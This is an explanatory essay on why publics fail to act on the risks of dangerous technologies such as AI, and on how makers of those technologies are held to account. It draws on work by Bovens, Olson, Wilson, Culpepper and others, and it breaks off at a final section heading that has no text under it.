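# Public indifference to dangerous technology and the ways of holding its makers to account

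## What is public indifference, and what is accountability?

Public indifference to a dangerous technology is a population's failure to act on the technology's risks. People do not vote on the matter, write to their representatives, join campaigns or change what they buy. Accountability means that a powerful actor, such as a company or a ministry, must explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Indifference matters to accountability because democracies rely indirectly on the public for much of the pressure that keeps powerful actors answerable. The question of what happens when that pressure is weak has come up with nuclear power, pesticides, new medicines and artificial intelligence (AI).

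Indifference in this sense describes how people behave, and those who do nothing may still hold strong views. In February and March 2026, 65% of US adult citizens told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, that government had done too little to regulate AI. A person can hold that view and never act on it, for several different reasons.

### Four conditions that look like indifference

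Suppose a pollster asks four people whether they have done anything in the past year about the risks of the most capable AI systems, and all four say no. Real publics include people like each of them.

Walter, a retired bus driver, uses a chatbot for recipes. He has never heard that specialists worry about criminals using such systems to break into computer networks, so he does not know there is anything to act on. He could learn this from a news report or a warning label.

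Dana has heard of the risks but has no firm view of them. If a pollster asks whether the government should license powerful AI models, she says yes, but a month later she might just as easily say no. Many answers to pollsters are like this. When researchers in the late 1950s asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart, only about 65% took the same side of a typical issue both times, compared with the 50% expected from random answers. Andersen, Mayerl and colleagues (2023) asked people online about topics that did not exist, so any opinion they gave was a pseudo-opinion, an answer with no settled view behind it. According to Quinnipiac University (2026), the share of Americans offering no opinion on whether AI will do more good or harm in their daily lives fell from 18% in April 2025 to 11% in March 2026, though nobody knows how many of the new answers are firm.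 Another alarming fact would do little to help Dana form a firm view. She needs time and a chance to hear people she trusts debate the competing proposals.

Joan has favoured AI licensing for years and will go on favouring it. But her rent has risen, her mother needs care, and she votes on housing and health. More information or debate would not change what she does, since she has had both. She might act if AI came to matter more to her, for instance by threatening her job, or if acting took less effort. Otherwise, she needs institutions that protect her even when she is not thinking about AI.

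Marcus knows the risks, has made up his mind and puts AI near the top of his list, but he does nothing because he thinks the companies will build whatever they like. The communication scholar Joseph Turow found the same attitude among internet users. He calls it resignation, meaning that a person believes a bad outcome is inevitable and feels powerless to stop it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported that, in Turow's 2015 survey, more than half of Americans wanted control over their personal data and believed they had already lost it. Those who knew more about marketers' methods were more likely to trade their data for a discount. So the information that would help Walter might make Marcus more passive.

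Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), treat resignation as a rational response and argue that routine company practices encourage it. For example, companies often make privacy settings confusing on purpose. Route Fifty's *Why people don't demand data privacy* (2025) concludes that nudging people will achieve less than removing the causes of their helplessness. For Marcus, that might mean a complaints procedure that gets results or a campaign that visibly wins something. Others may feel as he does. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 36% of respondents were confident that the federal government could regulate AI properly. Doubting the government differs from thinking one's own efforts useless, but it makes that belief easier to hold.

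An observer who sees only behaviour cannot tell resigned people from unconcerned ones. Turow warned that marketers could misrepresent resigned customers as unconcerned, and the developers of a risky technology could do the same with the public.

### Salience and latent opinion

Joan's case depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, rather than which side they take. Political scientists often express salience as a weight. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) draws on models in which a voter judges a politician by the distance between their positions on each issue, multiplied by the weight the voter gives that issue. The weights add up to one, so an issue can gain weight only if another loses it.

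Measuring the weights is harder than defining them. Pollsters usually ask people to name the most important problem facing the country, and Wlezien objects that this question mixes how important an issue is with how much of a problem it is. Let *b* be the weight a person gives an issue, *S* what she wants and *Q* what she has. The gap |*S* − *Q*| measures how far the issue is a problem, and in the simplest version *b* × |*S* − *Q*| measures how far it is an important problem. The respondent names the issue with the highest product. Suppose a voter gives AI a weight of 0.3 and inflation 0.2, with a gap of 2 on AI and 4 on inflation. The products are 0.6 and 0.8, so she names inflation, although she cares more about AI. If prices settle and the inflation gap shrinks to 2, its product drops to 0.4 and she names AI, although neither AI nor her view of it has changed.

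Wlezien found this pattern in Gallup polls. Between 1973 and 2000, Americans named economic problems more often when the leading economic indicators weakened, and foreign ones more often when dislike of Russia rose. He also noticed that hardly anyone complains that the environment is too clean, so when a government handles an issue well, including by preventing harm, the issue can disappear from the answers even though people still care about it. Asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" barely helps. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues*, found that the two questions drew very similar answers, and concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". A low rank for AI on such a list is therefore weak evidence that people do not care about it.

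Salience also varies between groups. Writing for Good Authority (2024), a political science website, Alexander Kustov and James Dennison describe "issue publics", groups of citizens who care intensely about one topic and turn out to vote and give money because of it. Polls show that most Americans favour gun control, but a small, highly motivated opposition has repeatedly defeated it.

In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key used the term "latent opinions" for views that people hold but do not act on until an event makes them matter. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, gives the example of John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would turn him out of office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls at the time did not show such strong feeling, but Kennedy acted as if it existed, and Zaller thinks he may well have been right. Polls can also overstate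 the force of an opinion, so a large majority in a survey may matter less than a view that no survey has detected. Zaller cites research by Gabriel Lenz, which found that voters readily adopt their party leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote.

### What accountability requires

The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as an arrangement in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, a particular person or body such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers often use the word more loosely, as general praise for good government, but an observer can check whether an arrangement meets Bovens's definition.

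Bovens's definition excludes transparency alone, consultation, and some forms of control. A company that publishes a safety report on its website is transparent, but it has addressed nobody in particular, and nobody has the right to question it. The company would meet Bovens's conditions if the law required it to bring the report to an agency that could question its engineers and block a product. Consultation does not count because it gathers views before a decision, while accountability concerns past conduct. A government can also control a company through a subsidy or an order without holding it accountable, if it does not ask the company to explain itself.

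Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of consequences. Bovens includes it because without it an actor is merely supplying information. The forum only has to be able to punish the actor. Consequences may be formal, such as fines, or informal. In the case of Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner accused of nepotism, Bovens counts both the court proceedings and the damage that the publicity did to her name and career.

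Bovens wrote about public bodies, which answer to at least five types of forum: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. Companies answer to the same types, whose powers differ greatly. Courts apply detailed legal standards, while interest groups and the general public, which make up the social type, often have no way to pass judgement or impose a penalty. Any forum may also face what Bovens calls the problem of many hands, in which so many people contributed to a decision that outsiders cannot establish who should answer for it.

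### The chain from voter to company

Voters seldom hold the maker of a technology to account themselves, and instead delegate the job. In Bovens's description of parliamentary democracies, voters hand power to representatives, who hand most of it to ministers, who hand much of it to civil servants and agencies. Accountability runs the other way, so each body in the middle of the chain is both a forum that holds the body below to account and an actor that answers to the body above. A regulated company sits at the end of this chain, but it is not the regulator's agent, and nobody delegated its powers to it. It generally has to answer to a regulator only where legislators have created that duty, so its accountability to the regulator depends on all the earlier links.

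The first link, between voters and legislators, is known to weaken when voters stop watching, and the effects are fairly well documented. In *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, Snyder and Strömberg (2010) studied US congressional districts that match local newspaper markets poorly, where members of Congress get little local coverage for reasons unconnected with their work. Voters in those districts were less likely to recall their representative's name and less able to rate them. Their representatives testified less often at congressional hearings and broke less often with their party, and the districts received less federal money. The link is probably weaker still in state legislatures, since voters' knowledge of their state legislators is "dismally low", according to Political Science Now. These findings concern services to a district. Restraining a technology benefits the whole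 country and brings a legislator little local credit, so public inattention may well reduce legislators' effort there even more.

The damage is harder to see between legislator and regulator, because an agency can go on inspecting and reporting while nobody above it reads the reports. Bovens observes that ombudsmen and many audit offices can expose mismanagement but cannot enforce a remedy; they depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. If members of parliament expect no reward from voters for applying that pressure, mismanagement may be exposed but not corrected. Members may also fail to give the agency money, staff or legal powers, or never set it up.

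When voters are not following an issue, the regulator has to deal with the company using the powers and staff it already has. It may lack the authority to demand documents or the experts to understand them. The company still has every reason to follow the issue. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls policymaking under these conditions "quiet politics."

### What makes a technology hard to restrain

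Some technologies put more strain on this chain than others, partly because they combine private gain with shared risk. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the economist Vilfredo Pareto's observation that if everyone refrains from some harmful act except one person, that person gains far more than he loses through his share of the damage to the community. Similarly, a company that releases a risky product keeps the revenue and bears only a small part of the danger. Citizens have a similar incentive to free ride, since each can leave the work of restraint to others.

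Rarity makes public indifference worse. The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies can learn from experience to prevent the overuse of shared resources, but that they misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes. Cars crash every day, so engineers, insurers and drivers learn from the crashes. A technology that does no visible harm for thirty years and then a great deal in a week gives them no earlier accidents to learn from, and the people who warned against it look wrong until the harm occurs.

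Technical complexity hinders both the public and the forum. In the 1960 US presidential election, the news that Kennedy was a Catholic reached almost the whole population and influenced even the least informed Protestants and Catholics. Few facts about a reactor's cooling system or a model's training are as easy to pass on. Complex technology also involves more people, which makes responsibility harder to assign, and it leaves a regulator dependent on the company to explain its own actions.

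Accountability is harder when a technology changes quickly, because a forum judges what an actor has already done. The forum needs time to gather facts, hear the actor and reach a judgement, and if the product changes faster than that, the judgement concerns something no longer on sale. In a 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Nuclear plants took years to build, so objectors at least knew when and where to object.

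### The case for inattention

There is a reasonable argument that most people are right not to pay attention. Nobody can follow AI, pesticides, bank capital and bridge maintenance at once, and Kustov and Dennison cite psychological findings that people can think deeply about only a handful of issues at a time. The chain of delegation exists so that representatives and experts can handle the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that voting also suits such problems better than private effort, because a law binds everyone and so nobody can free-ride on the sacrifices of others.

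An inattentive public still has some influence. Bovens notes that many actors anticipate a forum's bad opinion and adjust beforehand, and Kennedy feared how voters would react over Vietnam before they had expressed a view. Delegation can work well in this way if officials think the public might start paying attention. They have less reason to think so when the harm is so rare that it will probably happen in someone else's term of office, or when they believe the public is resigned to it.

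An attentive public can also demand bad policy. Zaller lists racism and fear of communism among the opinions that strongly influenced American history and that political leaders did little to shape. If Kennedy read the voters correctly, their latent opinion helped commit him to a war that many Americans later regretted. After one vivid accident with a dangerous technology, an aroused public might insist on banning a useful product and overlook a worse hazard that has not yet hurt anyone. Voters who start caring more about one issue may also care less about another, which may be just as dangerous.

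## Why do people who share an interest in safety rarely act on it?

People can know about a risk, agree on what to do about it and all stand to gain from doing it, and still do nothing. For much of the twentieth century, political scientists thought that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view, an observer could work out policy by adding up the groups on each side and allowing for how strongly they felt. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a shared interest does not produce shared action, even among rational people who agree completely.

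### Olson's argument

Olson defines a collective good as anything that a group cannot feasibly keep from some of its members once others have it. A law that makes a technology safer is a collective good because it protects people whether or not they campaigned for it. Each member of a large group can therefore reason that her contribution is too small to decide whether the law passes, and that if it passes she will benefit even if she did nothing, so she does better to keep her time and money. Everyone else can reason the same way, so the campaign gets no support and nobody gets the law they all want.

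Producers in a competitive industry would also all gain if they cut output and raised the price, but each earns more by selling as much as it can, so the price falls. Olson gives taxation as another example. Governments can appeal to patriotism, a common culture and the obvious usefulness of law and order, yet no major modern state has funded itself through voluntary contributions. Because he assumes perfect agreement within the group, disagreement cannot explain the failure to act. If he is right, persuading more people that AI needs regulating will not by itself make them campaign for it.

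Small groups act on a shared interest more easily than large ones. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Hume observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, since each sees that the project will fail if he drops out. A thousand people can hardly do the same, because each looks for an excuse to leave the work to the others. The economist Mancur Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from the shared good to provide it alone, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any one member contributes. A latent group can still act if it has "selective incentives", which reward individuals who contribute or penalise those who don't.

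In the mid-twentieth century, the American Medical Association helped its members defend themselves against malpractice suits and published journals that doctors needed. These services gave doctors a reason to join, whatever they thought of its politics, and Olson describes the association's political power as a by-product. College professors got their journals from separate learned societies, so their own political association had less to offer them and never became as powerful.

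### The condition for acting

The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook used a short formula in 1968 to explain why people vote, and it fits Olson's argument well. A person has reason to act when

*p* × *b* + *s* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that her own effort decides the outcome, and *b* is what she would gain from success. The term *s* covers any private reward for taking part, such as a useful service, a friend's approval or a clear conscience, and *c* is what she gives up to take part.

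Suppose that a hundred million people each bear $200 of expected harm from a risky AI system, and that four firms would each gain $2 billion if the government left it alone. The public's total stake is $20 billion, and the firms' is $8 billion. If a citizen puts $50 worth of time and money into the campaign for regulation and has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result, her expected benefit from changing it is $200 ÷ 1,000,000, or $0.0002. Unless she also gets almost $50 worth of personal benefit from taking part, she has no self-interested reason to do so. One of the firms considers a $100 million campaign that would raise its chance of success by ten percentage points. Ten per cent of $2 billion is $200 million, so the campaign is worth twice what it costs. The citizens could match the firm's spending by giving a dollar each, but none of them has a self-interested reason to contribute.

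The firms can also free-ride on one another, since they all benefit if regulation fails. In the example this does not stop them, because any one of them would profit from paying for the whole campaign. If the campaign cost $300 million instead, no firm would pay alone, but the four could contribute $75 million each and would soon notice if one refused. Olson found that real business lobbies were often about this small. Of 421 trade associations in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. The National Consumers' League, by contrast, had enrolled less than a thousandth of 1% of consumers. Business as a whole is another large latent group, so Olson did not think it always gets its way. He expected particular industries to have outsized power mainly on questions that matter especially to them.

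The ten-point gain is the least certain number in the example. The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues compared the resources of competing lobbies and, according to a review from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that money and lobbyists had little relation to policy outcomes. But they studied issues that lobbyists were already working on. Such a study would miss the groups that never organised, which were the ones that worried Olson most.

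Even a larger personal stake gives the citizen little reason to act. Suppose she believes that AI has a 10% chance of killing her, values her life at $10 million and thinks that regulation would remove the danger entirely. Her *b* is now $1 million, but her effort still has a one-in-a-million chance of mattering, so it is worth $1 to her. Olson allowed an exception for utopian movements, whose members may expect a benefit so large that even a tiny share of it justifies the effort.

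Concern for other people changes the result much more. If she counts everyone's $200 as equal to her own, *b* becomes $20 billion and her $50 effort is worth $20,000. Even if she values a stranger's dollar at only a hundredth of her own, the effort is worth about $200. Olson denied that unselfishness would help, because a rational altruist would not make a sacrifice too small for anyone to notice, like a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. But a campaign can win or lose, and one person's effort may have a tiny chance of helping a hundred million people. Whether that chance justifies spending $50 depends on *p*, which nobody can measure. If *p* is one in a billion, the effort is worth only $20 even to someone who cares about everybody equally.

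### Rational ignorance

Olson's citizen already knows which policy she wants, but the economist Anthony Downs had argued in 1957 that most voters have little reason to find out. A voter who spends an evening comparing AI bills improves only one vote among millions, so her research is much less likely to affect what she gets than if she had spent the evening choosing a car. Political scientists call the decision to skip this research rational ignorance. It need not involve conscious calculation, since people can fall into the habit of learning about things they can affect.

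Inattention is one reason the link between voters and legislators weakens. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese points out that voters who do not follow policy proposals cannot reward the politicians who help them or punish those who hurt them. A company lobbyist, by contrast, studies the details of an AI bill as part of the job.

Downs's reasoning doesn't easily explain why people vote. If going to the polls is any burden, a self-interested person should usually stay home, yet millions of people vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this one of the most notorious failures of rational choice theory. Olson answered that the burden of voting is so small that people ignore it. He quotes Samuel Johnson's remark that the English of his day would have voted twenty to one to bring back the exiled Stuart kings but would not have given twenty shillings to do it. Answering a pollster is even less of a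 burden than voting, so a survey can show a large majority for AI regulation even if very few people donate or write to legislators.

### Wilson's four types of politics

Olson's argument is about groups, but the same people may face different opponents on different proposals. The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted proposals by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Stanford GSB's teaching notes, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), give an older example of each type. The AI examples were added for this report.

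| Costs fall on | Benefits go to | Wilson's name | Older example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | Few | Client politics | River and harbour projects | Exempting AI developers from liability |
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing tax loopholes | Compulsory safety tests for the most capable models |
| Few | Few | Interest group politics | Telecommunications | Making developers pay publishers for training data |
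| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Increases in welfare | Tax-funded defences against AI-aided cyberattacks |

Most proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe fall under entrepreneurial politics, because a few developers would pay for the tests and delays while almost everyone would be slightly safer. The beneficiaries are unusually hard to organise. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a chapter from a textbook on political analysis, remarks that future victims of gun violence are badly organised partly because they do not yet know who they are. People whom an AI disaster might hurt in ten years do not know who they are either. Campaigning is easier for authors whose books developers have used for training and for people living beside a planned data centre, because they know they are affected.

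AI as a subject has no fixed place in Wilson's grid. Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, notes that Wilson classifies changes in policy, so each proposal has to be placed separately. Wilson also classifies them by the costs and benefits people perceive. If developers persuade voters that safety tests would make everyone's software more expensive, the politics of testing may change even if the real costs stay the same.

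*Assessing the Lay of the Land* objects that politics partly determines costs and benefits, because a well-placed lobby can shift them while legislators are writing the bill. It instead sorts proposals by whether supporters and opponents have organised effectively. A testing bill starts out with organised opponents and unorganised supporters, and becomes an ordinary contest between interest groups once somebody organises the supporters. This scheme is more useful to a campaigner than Wilson's original because organisation is something she can change. However, it explains less, because it takes for granted the difference in organisation that Olson and Wilson were trying to account for.

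### Users as political allies

Some companies can also win the public's support against regulation. *Are We All Amazon Primed* (Culpepper and Thelen, 2019) argues that companies such as Uber, Google and Amazon have "platform power", which they gain by growing until people rely on them every day and reach them directly through their phones. Politicians expect these users to be angry if a new rule removes or worsens the service, so they hold back from regulating even before the company lobbies them. People also depend on electricity companies but generally want the state to keep prices down, whereas users of a cheap and convenient platform are more likely to see the state as a threat to it.

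A platform can also make it very easy for its users to act. When American cities considered regulating Uber, the company often added a tab to its app that let passengers send the city government an objection by pressing a button. Uber reduced *c* in the formula almost to zero, solved its users' collective action problem, and also chose what they would ask for. In an interview for Good Authority's *Uber wants to limit its drivers' rights in California*, Thelen discussed a similar case in Australia, where Google used its services to turn citizens against a law that would make it pay for news.

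Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between a company and its users to break down when users discover that the company's interests conflict with their own, or when an issue makes them think as citizens instead of consumers. In 2018 Facebook users learned how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained their data. Soon afterward, a sweeping privacy bill in California went from draft to law in a week. In Denmark, taxi companies and unions turned the argument over Uber into one about drivers who avoided the taxes that pay for the welfare state. A union's comic videos on the subject drew over 2.4 million views in a country of 5.7 million people. Airbnb had a different problem in New York, where many of its customers could not vote because they lived elsewhere.

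Culpepper and Thelen chose these cases to illustrate an idea, and they acknowledge that platforms were too new for a systematic test. It is hard to know how often politicians feared a company's users and how often they just liked the product. The article also predates the spread of chatbots. Someone who uses a chatbot for work every day may come to depend on it in much the same way, and its developer could easily show her a political message. But Culpepper and Thelen see no theoretical reason for users to oppose a rule that leaves the service as convenient as before. Users would not notice many of the possible safety tests, but they would notice if a regulator tried to withdraw a popular model, and the developer would probably find plenty of allies.

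### Why some movements form anyway

Olson claimed that self-interested members of a large group will contribute nothing. A chapter by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom records that this soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". In laboratory experiments, however, players who receive money and can put some into a shared pot usually contribute around half of it at first and less in later rounds. People have also campaigned for causes in which they had no personal stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions the American League to Abolish Capital Punishment, hardly any of whose members can have expected to face execution.

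Olson replied that a guilty conscience troubles only those who failed to do their part, so it works as a selective incentive and belongs in *s*. But *s* can then explain any action after the event. Olson saw this, and wrote that if every charitable act counts as rational, the theory is "no longer capable of empirical refutation". He therefore left moral motives out of his explanations and conceded that his theory offers little insight into philanthropic and religious lobbies. This is a serious limitation here because people who campaign against AI catastrophe are trying to protect strangers, including people not yet born, which makes them more like a philanthropic lobby than a farmers' union.

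A cause can also use an organisation that people joined for another reason. Olson suggests that the Anti-Saloon League, which fought for the prohibition of alcohol in the United States, could count as a by-product of the Protestant churches that supported it. The churches already had members, meeting places and regular collections. A campaign for AI safety could use trade unions or professional bodies in the same way, if it could persuade them that the issue concerned them.

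In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described what can happen when people watch one another instead of deciding alone. In his model, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before that person will join them. In a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with a threshold of 0 starts protesting, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, and the protest grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, a poll would find almost no difference in the crowd, but the first person would protest alone.

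The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. Many people had hidden their dislike of communist rule because they feared punishment, which also hid how common that dislike was. Each new protester made it safer for others to follow, which lowers *c* in the formula. Each may also have raised *s*, since staying at home became harder to explain to friends.

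Nobody in a democracy risks prison for wanting AI regulated, so Kuran's account probably fits employees who fear for their careers better than it fits the general public. But resigned people may have thresholds too. Marcus, who does nothing because he expects the companies to win, might join a campaign that already had a million members. Nobody can measure thresholds in advance, so these models are more useful for explaining a surprising movement than for predicting one.

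A movement that spreads quickly may still achieve little. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* gives the example of Occupy Wall Street, whose members camped near New York's financial district in 2011 to protest against bank bailouts and inequality. Some members drafted workable demands, but others rejected the drafts because they thought making demands would legitimise the people in power, and some opposed having leaders at all. According to the chapter, the movement had no effect on public policy.

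### Policy entrepreneurs

Leaders often have private reasons to do what ordinary members will not. Political scientists call someone who takes up a neglected cause and builds support for it a policy entrepreneur. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the American senator Howard Metzenbaum, who was neither poor nor a working union member but promoted laws for both the poor and the unions. He benefited if they voted to keep him in office. For a senator, *b* includes a career, and *p* is far higher than for a voter because a senator can write a bill and bargain over it.

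In an appendix added to his book in 1971, Olson agreed that politicians seeking votes can win benefits for people who have not organised, though he thought organised groups still had a large advantage. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* describes such entrepreneurial politics as an "unexpectedly powerful force" in the United States between 1966 and 1994. But a politician's reward depends on voters noticing what she has done, and rationally ignorant voters have little to notice when prevention succeeds.

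### Trumbull's objection

In *Strength in Numbers*, Gunnar Trumbull (2012) argues that consumers are not too scattered to influence policy. He thinks their main difficulty is less in organising than in convincing legislators that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. They succeed through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, which bring together activists, regulators and parts of industry. The members unite around a story about the public interest, such as protecting people from harm or giving more of them access to a product. Trumbull uses these coalitions to explain why industry has had less power over European farm policy and American drug policy than most people think.

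Resilience's *The logic of collective action* (2013), drawing on a review by the journalist Jonathan Rauch, gives several of Trumbull's reasons. Weak and scattered groups look less self-interested, so the public trusts them more. Olson also underestimated how much ideals move people to act. Officials sometimes take up the cause of people who have not mobilised. Franklin Roosevelt's government created a federal pension before retired Americans saw themselves as a group, and the pension led them to see themselves as one. Groups with a diffuse interest can also ally with groups that have a concentrated one, as consumers have done with exporters to oppose trade barriers.

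The pension is the hardest of these examples to explain with Olson's theory, because the law came before the organised group. An AI safety law might likewise create a smaller group of inspectors and testing companies with a stake in keeping it. Alliances are less dependable. A publisher might help safety campaigners put pressure on AI developers, then lose interest once the developers agreed to pay for its articles. Trumbull's cases show that diffuse interests can win, but not how often they do. Almost everyone buys food and medicine, and most people can picture being harmed by them, but it is harder to build a coalition around a harm that has not happened.

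David Bollier adds in the Resilience article that the internet has made it "ridiculously easy" for people to find one another and organise. That lowers *c* but does not improve any one person's chance of changing the result, and politicians may discount a message that took one click to send. The internet has also made organising easier for companies, as Uber's button showed.

### What survives of Olson

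Olson was wrong to expect almost nothing from large groups that lack coercion or private rewards, unless a sense of duty counts as a private reward, which would make his claim very hard to test. His comparison of small and large groups has held up better. If two interests are worth the same in total, the one held by fewer people will usually be easier to organise, because each has more to gain and can see what the others are doing. Trumbull's cases do not refute this, because the consumers in them won with help from officials or better-organised allies.

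Olson probably put too much weight on group size. In the worked example, the firms act mainly because each has $2 billion at stake, and they would still act if there were forty of them. Similarly, a single rich donor who cared enough about AI safety could pay for a campaign that a hundred million citizens would not fund. He did recognise that a group is more likely to get what it wants when its members have very unequal stakes. But a campaign that relies on one donor may end when the donor loses interest.

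The firms' advantage is greatest when a dispute goes on for years, because they can keep paying lobbyists from the product's earnings, while citizens who act from anger or a sense of duty have to find the energy again each time. After Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that American intelligence agencies were collecting data from the big technology companies, public outrage helped strengthen a European privacy law already in draft. Culpepper and Thelen still concluded that angry consumers soon forget, and expected courts and competition authorities to do more to check the platforms in the long run.

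## Does policy follow public opinion when few are watching?

Companies can keep lobbying long after public anger has faded, but this would do little harm if legislators followed majority opinion anyway. Whether they do seems to depend partly on how many voters are watching. Political scientists have studied this by tracing how a few countries wrote one kind of rule, and by comparing many poll results with the policies that followed.

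### How quiet politics works

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2010), Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on buying and selling companies. He summed up his main finding in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*: "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

Suppose a minister has to decide how far companies may go in defending themselves against a takeover. She would need months to learn the subject, and hardly any voters would notice the result. The managers of large companies already know it well and care a great deal about the answer. In another chapter, *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay*, Culpepper argues that political parties in this position usually defer to managers because they have little reason to build up expertise or pick a fight when winning would bring them few votes.

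Managers also help write the rules. Governments often pass technical questions to informal committees and appoint people from the industry to them. *Quiet politics*, a review of the book, cites Britain's Cadbury Committee, where senior managers helped write a code of good practice for companies like their own. Press coverage also tends to favour managers, because reporters who do not understand takeover law have to ask experts.

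Businesses can have this influence without bribery or even campaign donations. Culpepper thinks donations matter less than lobbying skill and deference to managers. If he is right, limits on election spending would leave most of this influence in place. A manager may well know more than the minister who defers to him, but he also has more to gain from the decision, and the minister may have nobody on her staff who can tell expert advice from self-interest.

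### Takeover rules in four countries

In a hostile takeover, an investor buys control of a company against the wishes of its managers, who may then lose their jobs. Takeovers can also lead to layoffs, so the public has a stake in the rules, but few people pay attention to them. Culpepper compared France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and concluded that in all four the managers of large firms got the rules they wanted, often against strong political opposition.

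France and Germany ended up with roughly the opposite of what their leaders had called for. The German chancellor Gerhard Schröder welcomed hostile takeovers in 1999, and the French prime minister Dominique de Villepin appealed for "economic patriotism" in 2005. Yet takeovers remained rare in Germany, while France opened its companies to them. In *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany*, Culpepper traces the difference to the managers. During the 1990s many French firms began to grow by buying other companies, so their managers gave up the long-term shareholdings that had protected French business from takeovers. Because these arrangements were informal, the managers could end them without parliament's help.

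In the Netherlands, the Liberal Party was in government from 1994 to 2006 and wanted to weaken companies' takeover defences, as did the lobby for large investors. According to *The Netherlands and the Myth of the Corporatist Coalition*, Culpepper's chapter on the country, a well-organised managers' lobby defeated them every time. In June 1997 a committee led by Peters, a former chief executive, published 40 recommendations on how to run companies. Eurofound's *Corporate governance Dutch system under fire* records that trade unions, which had no seat on the committee, criticised it for neglecting workers. Dutch companies largely ignored the recommendations. Scholars of finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that its managers achieved their main aim, which was to keep their takeover defences.

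Japan fits the theory less well. Between 1996 and 2005, Japanese companies lost the protection of friendly long-term shareholders, and takeover disputes moved to the courts. The Japan Times' *Governance rules often spun by managers* (2007) reported Culpepper's view that executives, with help from bureaucrats, had played a large part in framing the public debate. But in *Managers, Bureaucrats, and Institutional Change in Japan* he admitted that nobody could yet tell how open Japanese companies were to takeovers.

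Managers in these four countries wanted different things and mostly got them, which is hard to explain by which party was in power. But voters paid little attention to takeovers in any of the four, so these cases can't show what would have happened if voters had cared. Culpepper therefore also examined executive pay, which voters sometimes follow.

### When voters start to care

Anyone can compare a chief executive's salary with their own. After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, Swiss voters learned how much managers had earned even at plainly failing companies. Campaigners launched an initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006 and collected the 100,000 signatures needed to force a national vote. Business opposed the initiative, but it passed in March 2013 with 67.9% of the vote (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*).

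Public anger can also lead to a law that doesn't give voters what they wanted. In 1993 the US Congress responded to anger about executive pay by ending public companies' tax deduction for top salaries above $1 million. But it exempted pay tied to performance, and this exemption, which few voters had followed, turned out to matter more than the limit. Companies gave their executives more stock options, and total pay kept rising.

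Salience can change quickly. In March 2014, only 13% of British adults told the polling company YouGov that Europe was among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later Britain voted to leave the European Union, and the subject dominated its politics. Morgan and Ibsen conclude from such cases that political actors create salience by setting the agenda and mobilising people. Politicians can also keep it low. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary campaigned loudly on culture and immigration while continuing to make quiet bargains with foreign manufacturers.

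Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, agrees only in part. He thinks voters in most places care about certain issues, such as immigration and income tax, nearly all the time, though the level rises and falls. AI policy probably includes both issues like these and issues that attract less attention. Parents readily care about what a chatbot tells their children, but a campaigner would have to work much harder to interest them in testing standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Morgan and Ibsen also think technical issues are less likely to become noisy, though they give examples of some that did.

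Business sometimes wins fights that the public is watching. Swiss business groups defeated a higher inheritance tax by warning that it would drive investment away. German banks deliberately drew attention to European rules on how much capital they had to hold. They persuaded unions and other companies that the rules would reduce lending to small firms, and won looser rules. British companies that wanted Britain to stay in the European Union gave similar warnings and lost. Their opponents dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear", and some well-known business owners campaigned on the other side. An AI developer that wanted to copy the German banks could look for allies among the small companies that use its models.

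By 2021 Culpepper thought populism had made quiet politics harder for business, because managers cannot rely on deference where voters and politicians distrust experts. Business associations had also become more divided, and single companies such as Google and Amazon often mattered more than the associations he had studied. But ministers and companies still made deals in private. He was more worried about the news media. In his theory, groups with little money can win by getting the press to cover an issue, because coverage convinces politicians that voters are paying attention. This works less well when people follow separate outlets that report different events.

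### How often policy matches majority opinion

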